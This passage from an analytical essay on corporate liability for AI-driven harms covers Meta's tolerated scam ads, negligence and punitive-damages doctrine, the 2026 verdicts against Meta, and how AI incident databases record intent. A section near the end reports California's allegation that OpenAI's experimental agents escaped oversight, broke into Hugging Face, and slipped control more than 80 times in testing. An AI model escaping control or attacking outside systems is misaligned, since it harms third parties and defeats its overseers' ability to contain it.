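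Staff described the financial effect of penalty bids as mixed. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, penalty bids were a partial remedy and not a way to make money from fraud. They are still strong evidence of knowledge, since Meta charged particular advertisers extra because it thought they were probably fraudsters, and then showed their ads. Managers might not have known that any particular advertiser was a fraudster, but they could be practically certain that a large group of suspects included many.

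Meta also seems to have been more lenient with big advertisers. According to the documents, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. The difference may be innocent, since a large account runs more ads and will attract more mistaken flags. Comparing strikes per thousand ads would show whether large advertisers got better treatment.

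### The revenue guardrail

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year. Meta's revenue for those six months was $90 billion:

0.15% × $90 billion = $135 million

A document from November 2024 put revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a celebrity or a brand, at $3.5 billion every six months. The allowance was 3.9% of that, and it also had to cover revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate ads by mistake. If those ads accounted for a fifth of the lost revenue, $108 million would be left for removing scams.

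Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge apparently took it more seriously, telling colleagues, "Let's be cautious," and "We have specific revenue guardrails."

Meta's targets partly support Stone. After executives presented a plan to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, they aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. If Meta replaced none of that revenue, the loss would far exceed the 0.15% limit. But honest advertisers might have bought most of the ad space instead, and Meta could then have met the target within the limit.

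If the limit was binding, it worked like Zuckerberg's rule against materially reducing engagement on Facebook. Once the team reached the limit, it would have had to let the next scam continue, however many people were losing money to it.

### Fines as a cost of business

The November 2024 document also concluded that revenue of $3.5 billion every six months almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." Another document projected penalties of up to $1 billion, which is less than two months of revenue from these ads.

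These documents prove that people at Meta compared the revenue with the likely fines. The comparison, as Reuters describes it, didn't include the victims' losses. The November document also recorded that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, instead of voluntarily doing more to vet advertisers. Stone denied that this was company policy. The document suggests that leaders accepted the harm because fines were cheap, but proving it would take records of what those leaders read and said.

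Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. This is some evidence that Meta was reducing the harm, though people may also stop reporting scams if they think nobody will act. According to a 2023 document, Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages.

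### The China team

The best evidence of a choice comes from Meta's business in China. The Chinese government blocks Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to people abroad. Those companies spent more than $18 billion on Meta ads in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of that money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In April 2024 staff told safety leaders, "We need to make significant investment to reduce growing harm."

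Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of the year the share fell from 19% to 9%. The team was then "asked to pause" its work because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document. Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%. If revenue from China had stayed at its 2024 level, the extra seven percentage points would be worth about $1.3 billion a year.

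Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered Meta to disband it. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters couldn't find out what Zuckerberg had done. The documents therefore prove that Meta had an effective remedy and stopped using it, but they only suggest that Zuckerberg was responsible.

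The documents contain better evidence of the motive. According to one, Meta lifted the freeze on new agencies to "unlock" revenue. Staff soon found that half of the advertising from the newly approved agencies broke Meta's rules, and the company brought back the freeze in late 2024. In February 2025 managers wrote that they would no longer try to make Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere, and would only "maintain the % of global harm". Stone later said Meta had decided this to concentrate on the most serious risks to users worldwide.

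In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million worth of banned ads in the previous month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection through Meta's Chinese partner agencies. These agencies benefited from a rule that let a flagged ad keep running until a person reviewed it, which could take days. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high."

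Instead, the enforcement team proposed closing a small group of accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month from harmful ads, and checked first that colleagues responsible for growth wouldn't object. Stone said the figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. Even so, the exchange is good evidence of a tolerated harm, because it includes a known harm, a possible remedy and a refusal on grounds of cost. However, it records what employees told each other, not a decision by senior executives.

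### The cost of checking who advertisers are

Meta also considered requiring every advertiser to prove its identity. It estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. In Taiwan and Singapore, where governments required such checks, Meta found in tests that scam ads fell by as much as 29%.

If the checks had the same effect worldwide, they would prevent about 1.6 trillion views of higher-risk scam ads a year:

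$9.9 billion ÷ 1.6 trillion views ≈ 0.6 cents per view

This calculation uses the highest estimates of the cost and the effect, and it counts the whole cost of introducing the checks in the first year. On these assumptions, the checks would be worth the money if 1,000 views of a scam ad cost users more than about $6 on average. That average covers both the people who lose their savings and the majority who ignore such ads.

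The 29% figure could be too high or too low. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their ads more often in other countries, and staff noted that the harm moved with them. A worldwide rule might work better because scammers would have nowhere else on Meta to go, but it might work less well if they got better at faking documents.

Competition is a weak excuse, because Google began introducing checks for all its advertisers in 2020 and has verified more than 90% of them. According to the documents, Meta could have introduced such checks in any country in less than six weeks. Its policy staff planned to announce checks for all advertisers in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The leadership had changed its mind, according to one document, which gave no reason. Meta instead adopted what staff called a "reactive only" stance,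 accepting universal checks only where the law required them. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from verified advertisers.

Meta's response to Japanese regulators also gives reason for suspicion. The regulators were searching Meta's public ad library to see how many scams they could find. Meta's staff identified the search terms Japanese users of the library relied on, repeated the searches and deleted the scams that appeared. They wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone pointed out that Meta also removed these ads from its platforms, so users did benefit. But staff chose ads by how likely regulators were to find them, so the search results could improve much faster than the platform as a whole. Japan did not require universal checks, and Meta began using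 the same search-and-delete method in other countries.

### Lawsuits and replies in 2026

The documents have led to several lawsuits against Meta. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, followed by the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and California's Santa Clara County in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue. *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the county cites the documents Reuters described. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's complaint draws on the same reporting. The number of lawsuits therefore adds little to the evidence of what Meta knew.

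Rhode Island added more recent examples, including an ad promising to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days, which had run in more than 2,000 versions. The state says scam ads are still widespread and easy to find in Meta's ad library. If so, the harm has continued well after the documents became public, though a few examples can't show whether it has grown or shrunk.

Some plaintiffs also accuse Meta of helping to make the ads. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers. Three users who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams made a similar claim in a proposed class action (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

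In November 2025, Horwitz placed test ads asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's software offered him ten new versions, one of which began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a "proven system". He declined them because they made false claims. The software probably rewrote the ad to make it more appealing without detecting that it was a scam, so on its own this looks like an accident. Now that Meta knows about such cases, letting the tool keep improving ads from advertisers it already suspects would look more like a choice.

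Meta disputes the accusations. A spokesperson quoted in *Meta Is Sued Over Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* said the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This shows substantial effort, but the 92% covers only ads that Meta removed. The 159 million can't be compared with the 15 billion scam ads a day in the documents, because the 15 billion counts each time someone sees an ad.

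MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta argued in one case that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content. No advertising platform could block every scam, but Meta could clearly reduce banned ads from China, because its staff had halved their share within months. The company then stopped that work.

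## What the distinction changes in liability law

Someone who sues a company over harm from an AI system doesn't usually have to prove that anybody chose the harm. Florida's suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies on several legal grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists two counts of negligence, two under product liability law, four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI pursued large fortunes "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", but some of the counts could succeed even if the state can't prove that knowledge.

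The main claims can be ranked roughly by how much a claimant must prove about the company's state of mind. The table gives typical American rules, except for punitive damages, where it gives California's.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What a win can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused the injury; the company's care is irrelevant | Compensation for injury and damaged property |
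| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and this caused the harm | Compensation |
| Punitive damages, on top of another claim | Clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud; malice includes conscious disregard of people's safety | A further sum to punish and deter |
| Fraud | The company knowingly or recklessly deceived people, meaning them to rely on it, and they lost by doing so | Compensation, and often punitive damages |

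Fraud doesn't fit neatly at the top of the scale because it concerns what the company said about a harm. A company can commit fraud by lying about a blameless accident, and it may commit none if it openly tolerates a harm.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability in California, a claimant can prove that a design is defective by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Either way, the company can lose even if nobody there knew of the danger. The company whose video app showed dieting videos to teenagers would be as liable for an injury in the first month as for one after the launch review rejected the fix.

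It is less clear whether an app is a product. The judge overseeing the Los Angeles social media cases ruled in 2023 that product liability law was a poor fit for the platforms, but let negligence claims proceed.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles much of this for its member states. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants don't have to prove fault, and they can recover for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

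Under the directive, a company still generally has a defence for an accident if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so the video app's owners couldn't defend themselves by showing that their support team never told the ranking team about the complaints. Companies are also liable for defects that arise because they failed to supply a safety update within their control. A claimant could use the rejected fix to show that the app was defective without having to show why the reviewers rejected it.

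Many of the harms in credit scoring and advertising fall outside the directive, because it doesn't compensate people for discrimination or purely financial losses. Its preamble also says that information is not a product, so companies will probably argue that a feed's harm comes from the videos and not from the software that picked them. The directive provides for compensation but not punishment. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

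### The Hand formula

Negligence law asks whether a company was careful enough, and the best-known way to put numbers on that comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether leaving it unattended was careless. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

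B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

The video app's fix would cost $40 million a year and prevent 60 million exposures. Suppose that one exposure in a thousand leads to a case of dangerous dieting, and that a case costs the teenager and the family an average of $2,000 in treatment and suffering:

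60 million × 1/1,000 × $2,000 = $120 million

The fix costs a third of the harm it would prevent, so rejecting it was negligent. The formula doesn't require going back to the old model, which would prevent another 90 million exposures, or $180 million in harm by the same calculation, but would cost another $460 million.

A company can fail this test without having considered it. In May, before anybody had traced the complaints to the model, a study might have cost $200,000. The fix is worth $80 million a year more than it costs, so if the study had a 5% chance of leading to it, the expected gain was $4 million a year. The company was therefore careless not to run the study, although the harm was still an accident.

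The answer depends heavily on L, and courts have no precise way to value a teenager's suffering. B is also less certain than it seems. Economists usually read it as the cost to society, which would lose much less than the company did if advertisers spent the $40 million elsewhere. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, and judges usually just ask them what a reasonable person would have done.

### What punitive damages add

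Under California's statute, punitive damages depend on the company's state of mind. A claimant can establish malice by showing that the company intended the injury, or that it engaged in "despicable conduct" with a "willful and conscious disregard" of people's rights or safety. Oppression and fraud are alternative grounds. For a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have had the required state of mind, or must have authorised or approved the conduct. A court therefore can't find malice by combining what the support, ranking and research teams each knew.

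In theory, the two tests combine as follows:

| | Nobody compared cost with harm | Senior managers compared them and refused the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The fix costs less than the harm it prevents | Negligent, but punitive damages are unlikely | Negligent, and punitive damages are possible |
| The fix costs more than the harm it prevents | Not negligent | Not negligent |

The difference between an accident and a tolerated harm changes the award in the top row. Both companies must compensate their victims, but only the one that tolerated the harm risks punishment.

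Another argument for punitive damages is economic and has little to do with attitude. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, base it on the fact that many victims never sue or can't prove their case. If only a quarter of the dieting cases led to compensation, the video app would pay $30 million a year, and refusing a $40 million fix would be profitable. Multiplying each award by four would bring the total back to $120 million. On this view, courts should increase damages most for harms that are hard to trace, even when they are accidents. A feed's effect on a teenager's mood is probably hard to trace.

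### The Pinto and the danger of doing the sum

Juries may depart from the theory in the bottom right of the table, and people usually cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) as the example. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's crash tests had already shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. According to the evidence, changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

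The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the result. It criticised Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits" and worried that, without punitive damages, a manufacturer might find it cheaper to pay compensation than to repair a defect.

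Popular accounts of the Ford Pinto case often centre on a memo that the jury didn't see. It compared the cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles, at $11 each, with the value of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. Ford used regulators' figure of $200,000 for a death and arrived at $137 million in costs and $49.5 million in benefits. Gary Schwartz explains in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote the memo for the regulators, about rollover fires in American vehicles generally. The jury saw a different report, which recommended delaying protection for fuel tanks until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

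Under the Hand formula, the memo's figures would have excused Ford from making the change. If the memo had valued each death and injury at three times as much, the formula would have required the change. The dispute is then over the value of a life, which is reasonable to argue about in court. But people who hear about such a memo often object to the company doing the calculation at all.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave nearly 500 jury-eligible people descriptions of a car company that had left a dangerous defect in place. Some versions said that the company had weighed the cost of a repair against the lives it would save. This analysis didn't make the participants more lenient. Companies that had put a higher value on each life tended to face larger punitive awards, possibly because the higher figure gave people a larger number to start from. If real juries behave the same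 way, companies face less legal risk if they don't measure a harm than if they measure it responsibly.

In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi blamed the courts' hostility to such analyses for some of the failings at General Motors, where staff were nervous about writing down safety concerns. He proposed that companies use the much higher values of life that regulators use, $9.1 million at the time, and that the law protect them when they do.

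One reply is that mock jurors are a poor guide to trials. Neil Vidmar, a scholar of juries, made this criticism of a larger group of experiments on punitive damages. Participants usually read a short summary and don't hear the company's witnesses, and there is usually no judge who can reduce the award, as the judge did in *Grimshaw*.

Another reply is that ignorance protects a company less than Viscusi's result suggests. A company that should have studied a harm can still be negligent, and deliberately avoiding the study can be willful blindness. However, negligence alone doesn't lead to punitive damages, and a plaintiff will find it harder to prove what managers suspected than to produce a memo. A company that doesn't measure the harm therefore keeps some advantage.

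Jurors may also have good reason to dislike particular calculations. The Hand formula counts losses to everyone, but Meta's comparison of scam-ad revenue with likely fines apparently didn't. Such a comparison shows whether a harm is profitable, and a court has no reason to reward a company for making it. But Viscusi's participants also punished companies that put a high value on life, so disgust at selfish calculations can't fully explain the punishment.

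### The 2026 verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In spring 2026 two juries considered whether social media companies were responsible for harm to young people. In Los Angeles, a young woman identified as K.G.M. said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported on 25 March that the jury had found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the dangers, and had found that they acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

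In the punitive half of the award, the jury went beyond carelessness. But "malice, oppression or fraud" is a single question with three possible grounds, so the answer doesn't show that jurors thought the companies wanted to hurt children, or even that all of them relied on conscious disregard. Godoy (2026), in *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, reports that the judge refused the companies a new trial in June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that she also refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July.

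The $6 million is less than Meta's average hourly profit in 2025, when it earned about $60 billion. The number of claims makes the potential liability more serious. About 3,400 individual complaints were pending in the main California proceedings, and if each won the same amount, the total would be about $20 billion. That is a high-end illustration, since many of the claims are probably weaker than the first.

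A second Los Angeles trial was due to test this. *Meta and Snap Face Major Legal Test* (Jones, 2026) describes two teenagers who blamed autoplay, infinite scroll and other features for compulsive use, depression and eating disorders. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with both during jury selection. In August, Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, which ended a trial and settled claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Settlements show what a company will pay to avoid a verdict, without establishing whether it knew of the harm.

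The New Mexico jury reached its verdict the day before the one in Los Angeles, in a case that relied much more on deception. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* says the jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to take measures to protect its youngest users. The $942 million total was about six days of Meta's 2025 profit. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) says investors seemed unconcerned.

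They had less reason to shrug in October, when New Mexico won a separate case about Facebook. The jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions about matters such as privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, explains how the penalty grew. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations, and the law allows up to $5,000 for each:

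43,899,720 × $5,000 ≈ $219 billion

The judge reduced the amount to $25 billion, or about $570 a violation. Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) also reported the order. The offence was misleading people, so the state didn't need to show that Meta had chosen to injure anyone. Per-violation penalties can therefore make a company pay much more for lying about a harm than for causing it.

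Critics of the spring verdicts argue that they punish speech and editorial choice. They say autoplay and infinite scroll wouldn't addict anyone if the videos were dull, so a jury that blames the design is partly blaming what other people posted and how the platform arranged it. American law largely protects platforms from liability for publishing users' posts, and the First Amendment protects editorial judgment. If companies must pay whenever a vulnerable person reacts badly to lawful material, they may remove much that helps or interests other people.

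The objection is stronger for some features than for others. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as expression. It left open how to treat feeds that respond only to what users do. Engagement ranking is close to such a feed, although companies also adjust it for content. A time limit or a reminder to stop involves even less editorial judgment. The New Mexico claims avoid part of the objection because they concern the company's own statements, but a promise about how much hate speech a site removes is still hard to separate from its editorial policy.

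### When an insurer says it was no accident

A company's lawyers may argue that a harm was an accident to avoid punishment or to get an insurer to pay. Meta's liability insurance covered bodily injury caused by an "occurrence", which all parties agreed means an accident. When thousands of people, school districts and states sued Meta over its effects on children, the insurers asked a court to rule that they didn't have to pay for its defence.

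They won. The Delaware Superior Court's *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), which applied California law, defines an accident as "an unexpected, unforeseen, or undesigned happening or consequence". It then asks two things of the lawsuits against Meta:

1. Do they allege anything other than strictly deliberate conduct?
2. If not, do they allege some additional, independent and unforeseen event that caused the damage?

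On the first point, Meta argued that many plaintiffs accused it only of negligence, and that it had never meant to cause addiction or depression. The court held that neither argument helped, because Meta had allegedly designed features to maximise engagement, and nobody does that by mistake. In an earlier California case, a landowner had contractors cut down trees on land she wrongly believed was hers. The cutting was still deliberate, whereas something like a worker dropping a chainsaw would have been an accident.

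Meta said it hadn't anticipated that users' posts would lead to eating disorders or self-harm. It cited a case in which a construction company's insurer had to treat an employee's sexual assault of a child as an accident from the employer's point of view. The court found the lawsuits against Meta closer to those against opioid distributors, where addiction was a foreseeable result of how the companies sold the drugs. It reasoned that the feed's design depends on people posting and watching engaging material, so harmful posts were not an unexpected, independent event.

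This meaning of "accident" is much narrower than the one used for the video app. In the app's first months, nobody wanted the harm or knew about it, but the engineers deliberately built a model to increase watching time. If the harm was foreseeable, an insurer could use the Delaware reasoning to argue that it was never an accident. An investigator could therefore call the harm an accident even if a jury found negligence and an insurer treated it as the result of deliberate conduct.

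After a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent, the company cited the verdict to try to reopen the case. The court refused in May, in its *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), saying that a company can be liable for negligence without triggering insurance that covers only accidents. The court also noted that it had ruled on what the plaintiffs alleged, and that Meta could still dispute those allegations at trial, so the decision isn't evidence of what Meta's managers intended.

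The ruling concerns the cost of Meta's legal defense, and the court has yet to decide whether insurers must pay any damages. Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). Critics in Risk Management Magazine's *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling* (2026) think the decision distorts what companies can reasonably expect from their policies. In Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), a lawyer outside the case says Delaware's courts have been "hollowing out" the duty to defend, which should be broad. Policyholders' lawyers make a similar complaint in Law360's *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*. They have a point, because almost all corporate negligence involves something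 the company did on purpose, such as selling a product. If that is enough to rule out an accident, the outcome has to depend mostly on the second question.

Google may get a different answer in its social media coverage dispute with its insurer, AIG. A Delaware court paused AIG's suit because Google had sued in California 16 days earlier (Santiago, 2026, *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California*).

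The insurance rule also gives plaintiffs a reason to be careful about what they allege. Accusing a company of deliberate design supports a claim for punitive damages, but it may remove the insurance that would have paid the compensation. That hardly matters when the defendant is Meta, which could pay the compensation itself, but someone suing a small AI company with little money might do better to allege a mistake.

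### Systems without intentions

Fraud, malice and some other legal wrongs require a state of mind, which is a problem when software makes the decision. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) suggest that the law hold AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or treat them as if they intended the foreseeable results of what they do. The people and companies that use the systems would remain responsible. Otherwise a company could escape laws that require intent by replacing an employee with a program.

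If an employee rewrote a scammer's advertisement to make it more tempting, a court could ask what the employee knew. When Meta's software did much the same to a reporter's test ad, no employee did the rewriting, so a court could not ask that question. Under an objective standard, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have let the tool do this, which is a workable test for compensation. Presuming intent is harsher because it would treat a foreseeable accident like a deliberate wrong. It makes most sense where a human doing the same job would have needed to know what was happening.

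In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis argues that the law should treat a company's algorithms as part of the company's mind, much as a person's notebook might count as part of their memory. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he compares some algorithms to employees. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and he would hold a company liable in the same way for algorithms it controls and benefits from.

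Treating AI systems like employees leaves the accident category mostly intact, because employers already pay for their employees' careless mistakes. Treating them as part of a company's extended mind could eliminate that category. If a ranking model had learned which teenagers would watch dieting videos, that information might count as corporate knowledge from the model's first week, months before any person could have acted on it. The D.C. Circuit's objection to combining pieces of innocent knowledge to establish guilt would apply even more strongly to numbers inside a model.

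Weil (2024) is less concerned with minds than with harms too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of an uninsurable disaster, even without malice or recklessness. Suppose that a system has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion more damage than its owner could ever pay. The expected unpaid harm is $10 million. If the system also has a one in 100 chance of a related accident that does $50 million of damage, a court could charge the missing amount then:

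$10 million ÷ 1/100 = $1 billion

The owner would face $50 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages for an event that nobody chose. This would give the company a reason to reduce the larger risk while it still can. But courts would have to estimate tiny probabilities of events that have never happened, and a tenfold error in the estimate would change the punitive award tenfold. That award would also be 20 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards beyond a single-digit multiple are constitutional. Weil's proposal would require a substantial change in the law, and it would separate punitive damages from blame altogether.

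### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing how far existing law can go in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The suit concerns a July attack in which the company's experimental AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of rogue machines and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after telling the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

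Foreseeability is a less demanding standard than choice. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign you have understood is close to recklessness, while missing it may only be negligence. The state doesn't say which happened, and for much of its case it may not have to, because California's Unfair Competition Law lets it seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for misleading or unlawful business practices, generally without proving intent.

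The other claim is public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the public's rights. Knowledge may matter more for this claim. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Incidents before the attack would be strong evidence of what the company knew, while later ones would show only that the danger continued.

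Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) emphasises the changes that the state wants a court to order. These would govern future conduct, so the company's earlier state of mind matters less for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have recognised. This argument about structural risk might persuade a legislature to regulate the whole industry, but if every major lab had identified the danger, OpenAI could foresee it too.

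### Where the accident label matters

For compensation, it usually matters little whether a company calls a harm an accident. The label matters much more for punishment and insurance. The video app's history shows how the answers change with the date of an injury:

| Date of injury | Strict liability | Negligence | Punitive damages | Accident insurance, on the Delaware reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
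| February to April | Possible, if the app is a defective product | No, if the launch test was reasonable | No | Possible, if the harm was unforeseeable |
| May to early September | Possible | Yes, if a careful company would have investigated | Unlikely, unless a senior manager ignored a serious risk | Doubtful |
| September to early December | Possible | Depends on how fast the company worked on a fix | Unlikely, if it worked in good faith | Doubtful |
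| After the refusal | Possible | Yes, if the fix was worth its cost | Possible, if senior managers understood the harm | Very doubtful |

The table has no column for fraud because fraud depends on what the company told parents and when. If in October, a month after the analyst's report, the company had advertised the app as safe for teenagers, it could face a fraud claim even though its engineers were still working on the fix in good faith.

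The distinction between accident and choice matters far more under some laws. Under the consumer bureau's 2026 lending rule, a borrower must prove that the lender discriminated on purpose to recover even compensation.

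## How incident reports record intent

People who keep databases of AI incidents usually have only news reports to go on, whereas a court can order a company to hand over its emails before deciding what its managers knew. Database keepers also have to reduce each case to a few fields. Depending on how those fields are worded, they may file a tolerated harm as an accident, as somebody else's misuse or as an intentional harm.

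### What counts as an incident

The best-known definitions come from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. An AI incident, as quoted by the blog beSpacific, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet.

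Because the definition includes "use", a system can cause an incident while working as its owners intended. The video app's dieting videos were a hazard at first and became an incident once a teenager fell ill. The definition doesn't depend on whether the managers knew, so a database that follows it needs a separate field for intent.

Many tolerated harms never reach a database. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection with more than 1,200 entries by late 2025, depends on journalists. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that it over-represents attention-grabbing events, and that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents. The same is true of a feed that makes millions of people slightly more miserable. Even when someone files such a case, the database records allegations and doesn't rule on every claim.

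### Two meanings of "intentional"

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says its researchers classified nearly 300 of the AI Incident Database's incidents between 2022 and 2024. Two people classified each incident independently. In the database, the field for intent reads, "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" For systems built to do harm, the researchers also recorded whether the harm that occurred was the expected one.

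This is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s standard of purpose. The answer for the video app is "no" both in February, when nobody knew about the harm, and in December, after the launch review refused the fix.

Hoffmann's later report for CSET divides incidents into six mechanisms. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", a consequence of using a system in a particular setting. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. Since outsiders rarely see how companies make decisions, the report treats cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent.

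That presumption avoids accusing companies without evidence, but it favours companies that keep secrets. The video app's harm would count as unintentional until the newspaper published the analyst's report, and the same harm from a rival with no leaks would count as unintentional indefinitely. The count of unintentional harms therefore includes an unknown number that companies tolerated.

A leak might not change the label either, because harm by design requires a harmful purpose. Hoffmann does use that category for online marketplaces accused of rigging their rankings against competitors. The marketplaces allegedly gained sales by hurting competitors, much as the anger feed gained reading time by upsetting users. The photo feed would be harder to place there because it gained nothing from its users' loneliness.

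The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosts another widely used scheme. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted them by three causal questions:

| Question | Possible answers | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human; AI; both together or unclear | 38%; 42%; 21% |
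| Intent: was the outcome expected in pursuing a goal? | Expected (intentional); unexpected (unintentional); not specified | 35%; 35%; about 30% |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment; after deployment; both or not specified | 13%; 62%; 25% |

These percentages describe what people have written about AI risk, so they can't show how often companies choose to cause harm.

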